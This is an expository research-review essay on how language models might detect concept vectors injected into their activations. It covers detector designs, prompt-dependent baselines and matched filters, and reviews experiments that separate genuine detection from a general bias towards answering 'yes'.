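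A layer also doesn't need a separate neuron for each direction. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study a layer that receives $m$ on-or-off inputs, only a few of them on, and has to determine for every pair whether both are on. Giving each pair its own neuron, $\max(0, x_1+x_2-1)$, would take about $m^2/2$ neurons. In their construction, each neuron instead reads a random subset of the inputs and fires when at least two of them are on. To check a pair, they average the outputs of the neurons that read both of its inputs. Other inputs sometimes activate these neurons too, but this is rare when few inputs are on, and averaging reduces the effect. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons needed grows as $\sqrt m$, up to logarithmic factors.

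A detector could share neurons in the same way, with each direction corresponding to a pattern across many neurons and each neuron taking part in many patterns. The layer would then need fewer neurons than Lindsey's one per vector. But we can't use this result to estimate how many neurons a detector would need in practice. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that one of the logarithmic factors in the simpler case, where the inputs are not in superposition, is already about $2.5\times10^{10}$ for a million inputs. The proofs also assume that inputs are either on or off, while an injected vector can have any strength.

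Adler and Shavit prove a limit in the other direction. A network that can compute any chosen list of $m'$ pairwise combinations, given suitable weights, needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ neurons, so $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ such features. They can represent far more, as the number of features that fit can grow exponentially with $n$. For 21,504 neurons, $n^2/\log_2 n$ is about 32 million, but the result doesn't specify the constant factor, so this figure only suggests that the limit is well above one feature per neuron. The bound applies to networks that must be able to compute any such list. As Shi and colleagues note, a network built for one fixed task can be smaller, which is how the construction by Hänni and colleagues uses fewer neurons than the bound requires.

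These limits are less severe than they look for a yes-or-no detector, because they apply to the number of separate outputs and such a detector has only one. The pooled sum covers every direction with half a layer because it does not record which direction moved. The limits would constrain a layer that also had to pass on which of millions of concepts was out of place.

Training may not find solutions that use few neurons, even when they exist. Shi and colleagues review experiments with a network of 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs. When trained on squared error, the network handled half of the inputs well and ignored the rest. When training penalised large errors more heavily, the network used five to seven neurons for each input and shared them between inputs, but its outputs were about a fifth too weak. A detector with too few neurons might likewise cover some concepts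 and miss others entirely, which would resemble Opus 4.1's failure to report some concepts at strengths that were sufficient for others. The resemblance is only weak evidence that the cause is the same, though, because the networks in these experiments are tiny.

Hänni and colleagues also show that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes all the pairwise combinations readable to someone who knows the weights. Finding an "anomaly" signal in a layer with a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the layer contains a detector.

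### What gated neurons add

Gemma's MLP layers use GeGLU, one of Shazeer's gated variants. *Gemma* (2024), the report on the first models in the family, describes replacing ReLU with GeGLU, and Ji's printout shows the same design in Gemma 3. The smooth function in GeGLU is GELU, $\phi(z)=z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

Gating makes squares easy to compute. Let both weight vectors of a neuron read the same deviation $z=w\cdot(x-b)$, and let both weight vectors of its twin read $-z$. Together they produce

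$$\phi(z)\,z+\phi(-z)\,(-z)=z^2\,[\Phi(z)+\Phi(-z)]=z^2.$$

The identity is exact because the two probabilities add up to one, and it also holds for Swish. With 10,752 gated neurons, a layer can compute the sum of squares over all 5,376 directions, which is the squared distance $|x-b|^2$ from the baseline. In the illustration above, thresholding this sum detects a vector of length 16 half the time in any direction, including the monitored ones for which the sum of absolute values needed a length of 104. The layer can also give less weight to directions that normally vary a lot by scaling the output of each pair.

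ReLU neurons can only approximate the squares, because each one is linear above its threshold. Squaring gains little for random directions, since the absolute values already reached 16, but it counts a large deviation along one direction much more than the same total deviation spread over many.

A gated neuron can also multiply together the activation's projections onto two different directions. This lets a single layer adjust what counts as normal to a limited extent, if attention has already brought the relevant information to the position.

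The construction needs a bias to store the baseline, and Ji's printout shows that Gemma's MLP layers have no biases. A direction along which the input is constant can serve as a bias, but normalisation changes how it behaves.

### How normalisation can make a large vector look like a detected one

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the model's normalisation as RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then applies a learned scale to each coordinate. Leaving the learned scale aside, every vector comes out with a length of $\sqrt{5376}$, or about 73. Injecting a long vector therefore changes readings that have nothing to do with it. If the vector is at right angles to the existing activation and $r$ times as long, every reading along the old activation shrinks by a factor of

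$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}.$$

A vector of equal length reduces these readings to 71% of their former values. A vector half as long reduces them to 89%, and one twice as long reduces them to 45%.

In a layer with true biases, this allows a detector made of a single neuron. Once normalisation has fixed the length of $x$, the squared distance $|x-b|^2=|x|^2+|b|^2-2\,b\cdot x$ depends only on $b\cdot x$, which one neuron can compute. With weights $-b$ and a suitable positive bias, the neuron fires whenever the activation no longer points closely enough along the baseline. It does nearly the same job as the 10,752 gated neurons, missing only changes along $b$ itself. But it responds to the injected vector's size relative to the existing activation, and would respond the same way to "bread" and to random noise of the same length.

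In Gemma, the constant direction that stands in for a bias shrinks by the same factor as everything else, so shrinking alone cannot push a neuron past its threshold. Gemma 3 also normalises the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream. If a layer wrote only the anomaly vector $o$, that vector would have the same size after normalisation however strongly the layer wrote it. Its size can reflect the size of the deviation only if the layer also writes other things.

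Length can still affect the answer through the final normalisation, just before the logits. If a large unrelated vector is still in the residual stream, the normalisation shrinks the lead of "No" over "Yes". Suppose the lead is normally 5, which gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7% if these are the only options. A vector as long as the rest of the stream and at right angles to it would reduce the lead to about 3.5 and raise the probability to 2.8%. The model would then report injections four times as often without having compared its activations with any baseline. The effect is small here, and it cannot make "Yes" more likely than "No" by itself. It could raise the probability more if the lead were smaller to begin with.

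Injecting vectors of equal length in different directions tests for this shortcut. Opus 4.1 noticed concept vectors much more readily than random ones, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* rules out vector length as the reason Gemma 3 27B detects some concepts and not others. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) set the length of each injection relative to the activation it was added to, so $r$ is known. They found that random directions of matched length did not let models locate the injection. One of Fonseca Rivera and Africa's detection-trained models rejected random noise of the same length as a concept vector 94% of the time. Normalisation may contribute to some reports, but a detector that measured only size would not produce these differences.

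## Why the normal activation depends on the prompt, and what a detector then needs

A sourdough recipe normally activates the "bread" direction much more than a question about tax returns does. Suppose that at some layer the activation's component along that direction is about 8 in the recipe and about 0 in the tax question. Injecting 8 into the tax question then raises its component to the recipe's normal level. A neuron that fires when the component exceeds 2 responds to both, and raising its threshold to 10 makes it respond to neither. So no fixed bias can make the neuron fire on the injection but not on the recipe.

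Activations in real models do depend heavily on the surrounding text. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the activation at position $t$ of text $c$ into four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = m + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}.$$

Here $m$ is the average over all texts and positions, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is what is typical of the position, $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is what is typical of the text, and the last term is the remainder. A fixed baseline can capture only $m$. The $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ terms cluster by document and topic. On web text, their average cosine similarity was 0.44 within a cluster and 0.10 between clusters in GPT-2, and 0.43 and 0.17 in Llama 2.

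In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured how much of an activation the preceding text accounts for. Combinations of the activations at the previous 500 positions could reproduce up to 80% of the variance at the current one. This overstates how predictable the activation is, because each combination was fitted to the activation it had to match. The researchers also trained a module to build activations in Gemma 2 2B from earlier ones, and it explained only 29% to 40% of the variance. A detector inside the model could do better than this module, since it could also use what the lower layers have computed about the current token.

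### The best detector with a known baseline

The earlier formula for the best detector used a fixed baseline $b$. In the original derivation by Fonseca Rivera and Africa, the baseline depends on the prompt. Let $H$ be the activation at one layer and position without an injection. Given the prompt $x$, they treat it as normally distributed,

$$H \mid x \sim \mathcal N(\mu(x), \Sigma).$$

The mean $\mu(x)$ is the baseline for that prompt. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which is the same for every prompt, describes how activations vary around the baseline across similar prompts, such as paraphrases. It doesn't describe variation between runs of the same prompt, because a transformer computes the same activation each time it processes the same text. $\Sigma$ therefore measures how far the exact activation tends to be from what one would reasonably expect for this kind of prompt.

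An injection of a known vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$ turns $H$ into $H' = H + \alpha v$, which shifts the mean to $\mu(x) + \alpha v$ and leaves the covariance alone. The detector has to decide which of the two distributions an observed $H'$ came from. Up to a constant, the logarithm of a normal density with mean $m$ is

$$-\tfrac12\,(H'-m)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(H'-m).$$

Take this expression with $m = \mu(x)+\alpha v$ and subtract the same expression with $m=\mu(x)$. The terms that are quadratic in $H'$ cancel, which leaves

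$$\log\frac{p(H'\mid \text{injection})}{p(H'\mid \text{no injection})} = \alpha\, v^\top\Sigma^{-1}(H'-\mu(x)) \;-\; \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v .$$

By a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, comparing this ratio with a threshold catches more injections than any other test with the same false-positive rate. The second term does not depend on $H'$, so one can absorb it into the threshold. What remains is

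$$s = v^\top\Sigma^{-1}(H'-\mu(x)).$$

The subtraction removes the part of the activation that the prompt accounts for. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions that vary a lot even without an injection, and the product with $v$ measures how much of the remaining deviation looks like the injected vector. Engineers call this calculation a matched filter.

Without an injection, $s$ has mean zero and variance $v^\top\Sigma^{-1}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1}v = v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v$. An injection raises the mean by $\alpha\, v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v$ and does not change the variance. Dividing the rise by the standard deviation gives the signal-to-noise ratio,

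$$\mathrm{SNR} = \alpha\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}.$$

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector catches a share $Q(2.33-\mathrm{SNR})$ of injections, where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. This share is 9% at an SNR of 1, 37% at 2 and 95% at 4. Doubling the injection strength can therefore take a detector from missing most injections to catching nearly all of them. If the injection could point either way along $v$, the detector should compare the absolute value of $s$ with a threshold.

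Written out, the statistic has two parts:

$$s = v^\top\Sigma^{-1}H' \;-\; v^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu(x).$$

The first part is a weighted sum of the activation with fixed weights, which any neuron can compute. The second is a single number that changes from prompt to prompt. A detector for one concept therefore needs only the expected activity along its own direction, not the whole baseline vector, and must subtract it where an ordinary neuron has a constant bias. Fonseca Rivera and Africa point out that a model is never explicitly given $\mu(x)$ or $\Sigma^{-1}$. They suggest that the models they trained to detect injections learned to approximate the subtraction.

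### The cost of ignoring the prompt

Suppose the reading along a monitored direction varies with a standard deviation of 1 among similar prompts, while the baseline varies with a standard deviation of 5 between different kinds of prompt. If a detector subtracts the right $\mu(x)$, only the smaller variation remains, so its threshold for 1% false positives is 2.33. With a fixed baseline, both kinds of variation count as noise. Their variances add, giving a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+25}\approx 5.1$, and the threshold rises to 11.9. The first detector misses an injection of size 2.33 half the time, while the second misses it 97% of the time.

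The 1% false positive rate is also an average over all prompts, and the false positives are concentrated on prompts with high baselines. On a prompt whose baseline is 15, three between-prompt standard deviations above the mean, the fixed detector raises a false alarm more than 99% of the time. On a prompt with an average baseline, it misses 99.8% of injections of size 9.

Even an imperfect prediction of the normal activation helps the detector. The table shows the detection threshold that gives 1% false positives when the detector can predict part of the variation between prompts.

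| Share of between-prompt variance predicted | Remaining standard deviation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.1 | 11.9 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 9.3 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 96% | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 2.3 |

Most of the reduction in the threshold comes only after much of the variance has been predicted. Predicting 40% of the variance lowers the threshold by only about a fifth, because the threshold depends on the standard deviation of what is left, which shrinks slowly at first. The percentages that Lubana and colleagues measured cannot be matched directly to rows of this table, because they cover all directions at once and include variation from one token to the next.

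A fixed baseline works better for a single concept than the normal distribution implies. Few texts mention bread, and if one prompt in a thousand does, a bread alarm with a threshold near 2.3 can fire on all of those prompts and still have an overall false-positive rate barely above 1%. But a fixed baseline still fails for a bank of alarms covering many concepts, because nearly every prompt is about at least one of them. The tax question, for example, sets off the alarms for income and deadlines.

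### What one layer can supply

If an MLP layer received exactly the same vector from the recipe and from the tax question with its injection, it could not distinguish them. In practice the vectors would differ, because the recipe's vector would also contain information about flour, ovens and instructions, and a detector can use those differences.

Suppose the input to the layer holds the bread activity that is present, $p$, in one direction and the bread activity to be expected, $e$, in another. The neuron

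$$\max(0,\; p - e - 2)$$

then gives max(0, 8 − 8 − 2) = 0 for the recipe and max(0, 8 − 0 − 2) = 6 for the tax question with the injection. Its weights and its bias are the same in both cases. One MLP layer can therefore make the comparison, provided that the expectation is already in its input. Its fixed weights cannot supply that expectation, because they are the same for every prompt.

The neuron can also compute the expected bread activity from the text's topic. If the input has a "baking" component that is 1 in the recipe and 0 in the tax question, the neuron can read it with a weight of −8 and get the same result. The weight then stores the general rule that texts about baking come with about 8 units of bread activity, and the input indicates that this text is about baking. When that information comes from words at other positions, attention has to move it to the neuron's position.

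A neuron can apply only a linear rule before its nonlinearity, but whether bread activity is normal might depend on a combination of cues. For example, it might be normal in recipes in general but not in recipes for ice cream. An earlier MLP layer could work out that combination first, or a gated neuron could multiply two cues together. Lindsey remarks that the real mechanism must be more sophisticated than one layer with a neuron per direction. The final comparison could still take place in a single layer, with the sophistication in the layers that prepare its input.

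### Where the expectation could come from

The most direct method is for an attention head to write a prediction that a later component subtracts. A head already computes a weighted average over earlier positions, so it could average their activity along the bread direction and add the result to the residual stream with a minus sign. Subtracting from the bread direction itself would remove information that other layers need, so the head would do better to write the result into a separate direction for the MLP layer to read.

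Lubana and colleagues' analysis method makes such a division. It uses attention over earlier positions to construct a predictable part of each activation and describes the rest with a small number of active features. In stories, the predictable part stayed similar within an event and changed at event boundaries, while the rest captured sudden changes. An injected concept unrelated to the text would presumably fall mostly into the second part. But the method is a separate tool trained on a model's activations, so it shows that the division is possible but not that the model itself makes it.

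Averaging over earlier positions goes wrong when the injection covers those positions too. Suppose the head copies activations faithfully and places a share $f$ of its attention on positions with the injection. Its prediction then contains $f\alpha v$, and the subtraction leaves

$$\alpha v - f\alpha v = (1-f)\,\alpha v.$$

The detector loses half its signal if half the attention goes to affected positions, and all of it if all the attention does. In Lindsey's experiment, only the text before the question is free of the injection. That text could serve as a reference, but a head that attends mostly to the most recent tokens would get little information from it. Zou and colleagues injected a vector at only one of ten candidate positions, which left nine for comparison. A model could solve their task by finding the position that differs from its neighbours, even if it had no estimate of the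 normal activation for the prompt as a whole.

An injection at layer 37 does not change anything in layers 1 to 36 while the model processes the prompt, even if it covers every position. A prediction written in those layers is therefore still correct when the vector is added, unless the vector overlaps with the direction that stores the prediction. But the lower layers have to predict the normal activation at layer 37 before the model has computed it. The protection also weakens during the reply, because the injection can change which words the model writes, and the lower layers then process those words.

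*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that ablating any one attention layer after the injection hardly affected detection in Gemma 3 27B. The ablation replaces the layer's output with its average from runs without an injection. If those runs use the same prompt, the replacement preserves any baseline the layer supplies for that prompt and removes only the layer's response to the injection. The result is therefore evidence against a detector that depends on how one attention layer reacts to the injected vector, but it leaves open whether attention supplies the baseline.

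#### Predictions the model already makes

Language models are trained to predict the next token, so they constantly compute one kind of expectation. An attention head could copy a prediction from an earlier position to the current one, where a neuron like the one above could compare it with the current activity. Attention could also make the comparison itself, since the weight a head gives to a position depends on how well a vector computed at the current position (the query) matches one computed at the earlier position (the key). Lindsey proposes heads of this kind, called concordance heads, to explain how Claude judges whether it meant to say a word that someone else put into its reply. The query would represent the word, and the key would represent what the model had been about to say.

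In that experiment, Opus 4.1 was also more likely to accept the word when Lindsey injected its concept beforehand, but not when he injected it afterwards, on the tokens of the follow-up question. So depending on where it is applied, an injection can either make something look out of place or corrupt the expectation so that it looks normal.

The same could happen when the model is asked about injected thoughts. The bread vector may carry both the concept of bread and an intention to write about it. Suppose injecting this vector adds 8 to the present activity and 6 to the expected activity. The difference grows by only 2, so a neuron with a threshold of 2 does not activate. If the ratio of these two effects varies between concepts, some concepts would be hard to detect even at high injection strength. This could explain the differences between concepts, but nobody has shown that the vectors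 contain both components.

#### Switching between detectors

A cruder solution needs only a rough indication of the topic. In a gated neuron, one set of weights can read the bread activity and the other, the gate, can read whether the text is about food. Suppose the gate's value before the Swish function is −6 in the recipe and 3 in the tax question. A bread activity of 8 then produces an output of about −0.1 in the recipe and 23 in the tax question. Other neurons with higher thresholds could respond instead in recipes, so that the layer holds several fixed baselines and the context selects one.

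This approach would fill ten entire MLP layers if each of 20 kinds of prompt needed its own full set of the detectors counted for Gemma 3 27B. The model could use fewer neurons by sharing detectors between similar contexts, but the baseline would be less accurate. Attention and earlier layers also have to identify the kind of text before the MLP layer runs. An injection at many positions could disrupt this step, since a strong bread vector may itself act as evidence that the text is about food and so suppress the bread detector.

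#### Combining many partial checks

The model might also detect injections without predicting how active each concept should be. Early neurons could each respond to activity along one direction, whether or not that activity is normal for the prompt, and a later layer could add up their outputs and compare the total with a threshold. The recipe activates bread but not income, and the tax question does the reverse, so the total may vary much less between prompts than the activity of any single concept. An injection would raise the total in either case. Because this method doesn't rely on a prediction, an injection at many positions can't disrupt it by corrupting one.

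Such a detector would respond to an unusual amount of activity, even if every active concept belonged in the text. The normal amount also varies. Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions needed to describe a model's activations grows steadily with position in the text, so a threshold that suits a short prompt might be too low for a long one. Later layers could correct for this, or give more weight to concepts that are out of place, but both would again require information about the context.

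*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a circuit that divides the computation in a similar way. Evidence carriers each respond along a preferred direction, and later gate features combine their signals. The gate features are most active without an injection and become less active when the injected vector is large in either direction. According to the paper, a single transcoder feature cannot compute this response, so earlier features must compute part of it. They would be needed even if the baseline never changed, because the requirement comes from the shape of the response.

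### Nearly every trial used the same prompt

Lindsey lists the small number of prompt templates as a limitation of his study. The main trials shared one prompt, so $\mu(x)$ takes a single value just before the reply. In those trials, a detector with a fixed baseline close to that value would do as well as one that computes the baseline from the prompt.

The absence of false positives does not help to decide between them. One hundred control trials with the same prompt all test the same value of $\mu(x)$. In the illustration with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the fixed detector has a false-positive rate above 1% on only about 3% of prompts, so a single prompt would most likely not reveal the problem. The seven rewordings of the question in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* do not add much, because they change the wording and framing more than the topic. Opus 4.1 needed a fairly strong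 injection, but that does not help either, because a detector with a fixed baseline would need one too.

The illustration suggests that a fixed baseline would not need much luck to suit this particular prompt, even though the models never encountered the experiment in training. A threshold high enough to avoid frequent false alarms on ordinary text would also avoid them on most new prompts, and a large enough injection would still exceed it. Lindsey's argument that the baseline must depend on the prompt applies to a detector that is sensitive and accurate across ordinary text, and his experiment does not establish that Opus 4.1 contains such a detector.

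### What varied prompts would have to show

To separate the possibilities, an experimenter would vary the prompt's topic and the injection independently, and ask about injected thoughts every time. The first of three possible detectors fires when bread activity exceeds 2, the second when the total activity of all concepts exceeds 10, and the third when bread activity is more than 2 above the level expected from the prompt. As before, a topic and an injection each contribute 8 units of activity.

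| Prompt | Bread activity | Total activity | Fixed bread alarm | Total-activity alarm | Prompt-dependent alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax question | 0 | 8 | silent | silent | silent |
| Tax question, bread injection | 8 | 16 | fires | fires | fires |
| Recipe | 8 | 8 | fires | silent | silent |
| Recipe, bread injection | 16 | 16 | fires | fires | fires |
| A bakery's tax question | 8 | 16 | fires | fires | silent |

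Lindsey's experiment corresponds to the first two rows, where all three detectors agree. The fixed bread alarm fails on the recipe without an injection, and the detector that measures total activity fails on the bakery's tax question.

A prompt-dependent detector with an accurate baseline would notice an injected bread concept as well in a recipe, where bread belongs, as in a tax question, because $H'-\mu(x)$ equals the injected vector plus ordinary variation in both prompts. Detection would be harder in recipes only if bread activity also varied more among recipes than among tax questions, which the assumption of a single $\Sigma$ excludes. A fall in detection on related text is therefore not a reliable sign of a prompt-dependent baseline. It would be much better evidence if the detector did not flag the same amount of activity when the text explained it.

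Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran a partial version of this test on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They replaced the model's "Ok." after the explanation of the experiment with the name of a concept, such as "Bread.", and then tested the model with and without injecting that concept. Without an injection, neither model reported one, so the word alone did not cause false reports. With an injection, detection mostly rose somewhat. The largest increase at any injection layer was from 22.7% to 34.1% in Qwen and from 28.7% to 36.5% in Llama.

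The result counts against a detector that fires only when a concept has no connection with the text, because such a detector would have become less sensitive. But a lone "Bread." is a strange reply to an explanation of an experiment, so it hardly makes bread normal in that context. It may have made the models more likely to report something odd when a concept was also injected. The word may also have activated the bread concept much less than the injection did at the point where the models answered.

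Images can change the context more cleanly, because the wording of the prompt can stay the same. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B a picture and asked what it saw, whether there was an injected thought, and what the thought was. In 151 trials without an injection, 150 of them with a picture of an object, the model reported an injection once. It named the object correctly in 147 of the 150 pictures, so it had represented the concept and treated it as something seen. This resembles the silent response to the recipe in the table. But with differently worded instructions, the model reported an injected thought for 93% of the pictures, often naming an association such as "temptation" for an apple.

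The picture also affected how often the model detected real injections. It detected 44.7% of injections at layer 37 when the image was plain grey, but only 15.3% when the image showed an unrelated object. To find out when the picture had this effect, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues replaced its activations with those of the grey image from a chosen layer onward. Correct reports returned to about their usual rate when the replacement started at layer 15 or earlier, but not when it started at layer 25 or later. The relevant information had evidently reached the text positions between those layers, well before the injection.

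A prompt-dependent baseline would need this kind of route, in which context arrives in lower layers and changes how later layers respond to the injected vector. But an accurate baseline would subtract the picture's contribution and leave the injected vector as easy to detect as before, so the fall in detection suggests that the picture did something else, at least in part. With the late replacements, the model described the injected concept as visible in 69% to 77% of trials, so it may have been attributing the concept to the picture. The effect was not general, since injections at layer 33 remained about as detectable with an object in view, and another model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, correctly identified injected concepts more often with an object than without one.

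A test with varied prompts would also have to distinguish activations that are unusual for the given prompt from activations that are unusual across prompts in general. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) told models in the prompt that they were obsessed with a concept, without injecting anything. Some models often reported an injected thought anyway. Such an instruction may well produce unusual activations, but they are expected given the prompt, so a detector with an accurate $\mu(x)$ would not flag them. The reports are evidence against such a detector in those models, unless they came from the wording of the instruction and not from any check on the activations.

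A more direct test would measure how active a concept is at the point where the model answers, when the text is about that concept. The experimenter could then inject just enough of the concept into an unrelated prompt to match that level at the same point, and compare how often the model reports an injection in the two cases.

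## November 2025 to February 2026: separating detection from a bias towards "yes"

All these tests treat a "yes" as a sign that the model has detected something. Lindsey's control questions had shown no general bias towards "yes" in Opus 4.1, but within weeks of his paper, people who repeated his experiment on open models found one.

Such a bias affects the gap between two logits,

$$g = \text{logit}(\text{yes}) - \text{logit}(\text{no}).$$

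If these are the only possible answers, the probability of "yes" is $1/(1+e^{-g})$. A general push towards "yes" would add the same amount to every gap, while a general loss of confidence would shrink every gap towards zero. In this invented example, the model starts fairly sure that it detects nothing and much surer that the Earth is not flat.

| | "Do you detect an injected thought?" | "Is the Earth flat?" |
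|---|---|---|
| No injection | gap −4, "yes" 1.8% | gap −12, "yes" 0.0006% |
| Injection adds 4 to every gap | gap 0, "yes" 50% | gap −8, "yes" 0.03% |
| Injection halves every gap | gap −2, "yes" 12% | gap −6, "yes" 0.2% |

Both gaps in the second row moved by exactly 4, but only the answer to the detection question changed, so comparing the answers alone would wrongly suggest that the injection affects only that question. Lindsey's control has this weakness because it compared how often Opus 4.1 answered yes. A better control would compare the gaps, ideally for questions that start with similar gaps, since shrinking changes a large gap more than a small one.

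A bias of this kind is one case of the causal bypassing that Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett described in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. Their concern also covers fine-tuning, which may make a model take more risks and separately teach it to describe itself as risk-seeking. Morris and Plunkett had exempted Lindsey's detection result because the meaning of an "all caps" vector has nothing to do with being injected, though they added a caveat after Shiller's comment. But a bias towards "yes" doesn't depend on what the vector means.

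### Control questions in open models

Victor Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, injected an "all caps" vector into the 22-billion-parameter model Mistral-Small-Instruct-2409 and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Without the vector, the model always answered "no". Increasing the injection strength shifted it towards "yes" until it gave that answer. Its response to "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" shifted in much the same way across layers and strengths. Random vectors had a similar effect, as did injections into smaller Qwen and Llama models.

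At a strength of about 6, Mistral answered yes to the detection question and no to the arithmetic one. Godet warns against reading this as detection, because when two rising curves cross zero at different strengths, the answers will always differ between those strengths. He suggests that a strong enough disturbance pushes the gap towards zero for any question, as in the last row of the table.

A reader who ran Godet's test on two Gemma 2 models got mixed results. With a "sandwich" vector, the detection answer changed to yes at strengths that left the control answer unchanged, but with "water" the two answers changed together. The answers separated clearly more often in the 27-billion-parameter model than in the 9-billion one. The reader found no consistent difference in the models' internals between cases where the answers separated and cases where they didn't.

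Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, measured the bias more systematically in Llama 3.1 8B. They injected ten concepts at eight layers and five strengths, but only on the tokens of one sentence, and then asked whether the model had detected an injected thought there. When scored against the model's usual preference for "no", detection accuracy reached 97.3% at the best setting. But at that setting, the injection raised the gap between "yes" and "no" by 3.19 for the detection question and by 3.22 for questions such as "Is the Earth flat?". Across all 40 settings, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average. The gap for the detection question started at −3.96, so even the largest of these shifts left the model preferring "no" on average.

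This is strong evidence that Llama 3.1 8B had no separate detection signal that reached its yes-or-no answers. But it doesn't fit Godet's explanation very well. From layer 8 onwards the average shift was slightly negative, so the injection made the model surer of "no". Shrinking a gap of −3.96 would have made it less sure.

Agastya Sridharan's *Introspection or entropy?* (2026) later extended the comparison to 14 open models and 50 concepts. On average, injections moved answers to the detection question no further towards "yes" than answers to factual questions. But the difference varied widely between models, from 4.1 logits further towards "yes" in a small Qwen model to 2.8 logits less far in a 32-billion-parameter model. The size of the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits before injection predicted much of the shift. Large gaps tended to shrink whichever answer the model favoured, so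 questions whose correct answer was "yes" often moved towards "no", although some models did not follow this pattern.

If injections do shrink gaps, the average difference between the two kinds of question is a poor measure of detection. In the invented example, halving every gap moves the detection question by 2 logits and the factual one by 6, a difference of −4. A real detection signal of 3 logits would still leave the difference at −1. Sridharan's average therefore neither supports detection nor rules it out.

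Sridharan also ran a version of the harder test that a commenter had proposed to Morris and Plunkett, which asks about a thought of one concept while injecting another. The models moved towards "yes" about equally whether or not the two concepts matched. Sridharan takes this as evidence against introspection, but a detector that writes the same anomaly vector for every concept, like the single-layer design described earlier, would give the same result.

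### Asking where the injection is

A general bias towards "yes" can't help a model identify where a concept was injected. In *Introspection via localization* (2025), Godet gave models five short sentences and injected a concept into one of them. He wrote the start of the model's reply, which stated that it detected an injected thought and stopped just before the sentence number, and took the next token as the model's answer. He injected each concept into each of the five sentences in turn, so a preference for a particular number could not raise accuracy above 20%.

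Models with about a billion parameters or more did better than chance, and accuracy rose with size. Gemma 3 27B reached 98% when Godet injected at layer 18 of 62, though this was the best layer in a sweep with only 50 predictions per layer. Godet, who had been a sceptic, concluded that small models could introspect.

Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked Llama 3.1 8B which one it was. The model's yes-or-no answers had shown only a bias, but here it picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time. In another task, they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. They also swapped the strengths to cancel any preference for the first or second sentence. Accuracy reached 83% for strengths of 3 and 7. Both abilities depended on injecting the concept in roughly the first six of the model's 32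 layers, and disappeared when it was injected in the second half.

To find out how the information reached the answer, Hahami and colleagues injected at layer 2 and measured how attention changed at the last position of the prompt. In layer 3, all 32 heads increased their attention most to the injected sentence. The correct sentence number emerged much later. Its accuracy under the logit lens rose from 28% at layer 4 to 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20 (chance was 20%, with five sentences), while the injected vector's trace in the residual stream faded. A late injection leaves too few layers for this process, which would explain why the model could not locate it.

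Every head in a layer responds, which suggests a general property of attention more than a specialised detector. A large vector changes the keys at the affected positions, so it probably changes how strongly most heads attend to them. The neighbouring sentences also provide a baseline, as in Zou and colleagues' later task with ten positions.

A correct location also doesn't prove that the model represents the disturbance as an injection. An injected vector might mark its sentence as the answer to any question about which sentence stands out. Godet checked one such question, "Which sentence do you prefer?", and accuracy fell to chance. But when another reader tried several questions on Qwen 2.5 14B, asking which sentence was abstract worked at least as well as asking about an injection. Some of Godet's vectors came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so they may have partly encoded abstractness.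 The model could then have read the injected content as a property of the sentence. Neither localisation experiment included trials without an injection, so neither could measure false positives.

### Injecting only before the question

In Godet's first study and in Sridharan's, the vector was still active at the position where the model gave its answer, so it could disturb the answer directly. Theia Vogel (2025), in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, removed the vector before asking the question. This is possible because transformers reuse earlier computation. At every position, each attention layer computes vectors called keys and values, which later positions read. Programs store these in a cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token.

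Vogel injected a concept into layers 21 to 42 of the 64-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while the model processed a user message explaining the experiment and a fixed reply of a pair of brackets. The injection stopped before the model processed the question. The text was the same with and without the injection, so only the cached keys and values could carry any trace of it to the answer.

Vogel measured the probability of "yes" as the next token instead of sampling replies. The injection barely changed this probability at first, but raised it much more when the first message also contained a document on introspection. The document explained how later positions can read a transformer's earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. Vogel also tested a version of the document with a false statement about where the injection was, and separately tested filler text of the same length. The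 last column of the table gives the change in the gap between "yes" and "no", calculated from Vogel's probabilities.

| Question and first message | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with "cat" injected | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, no document | 0.15% | 0.52% | 1.3 |
| Detection, document | 0.76% | 53.1% | 5.0 |
| Detection, document and false location | 3.3% | 22.3% | 2.1 |
| Detection, filler text | 0.02% | 4.2% | 5.4 |
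| Factual questions, document | 0.001% | 0.005% | about 1.6 |

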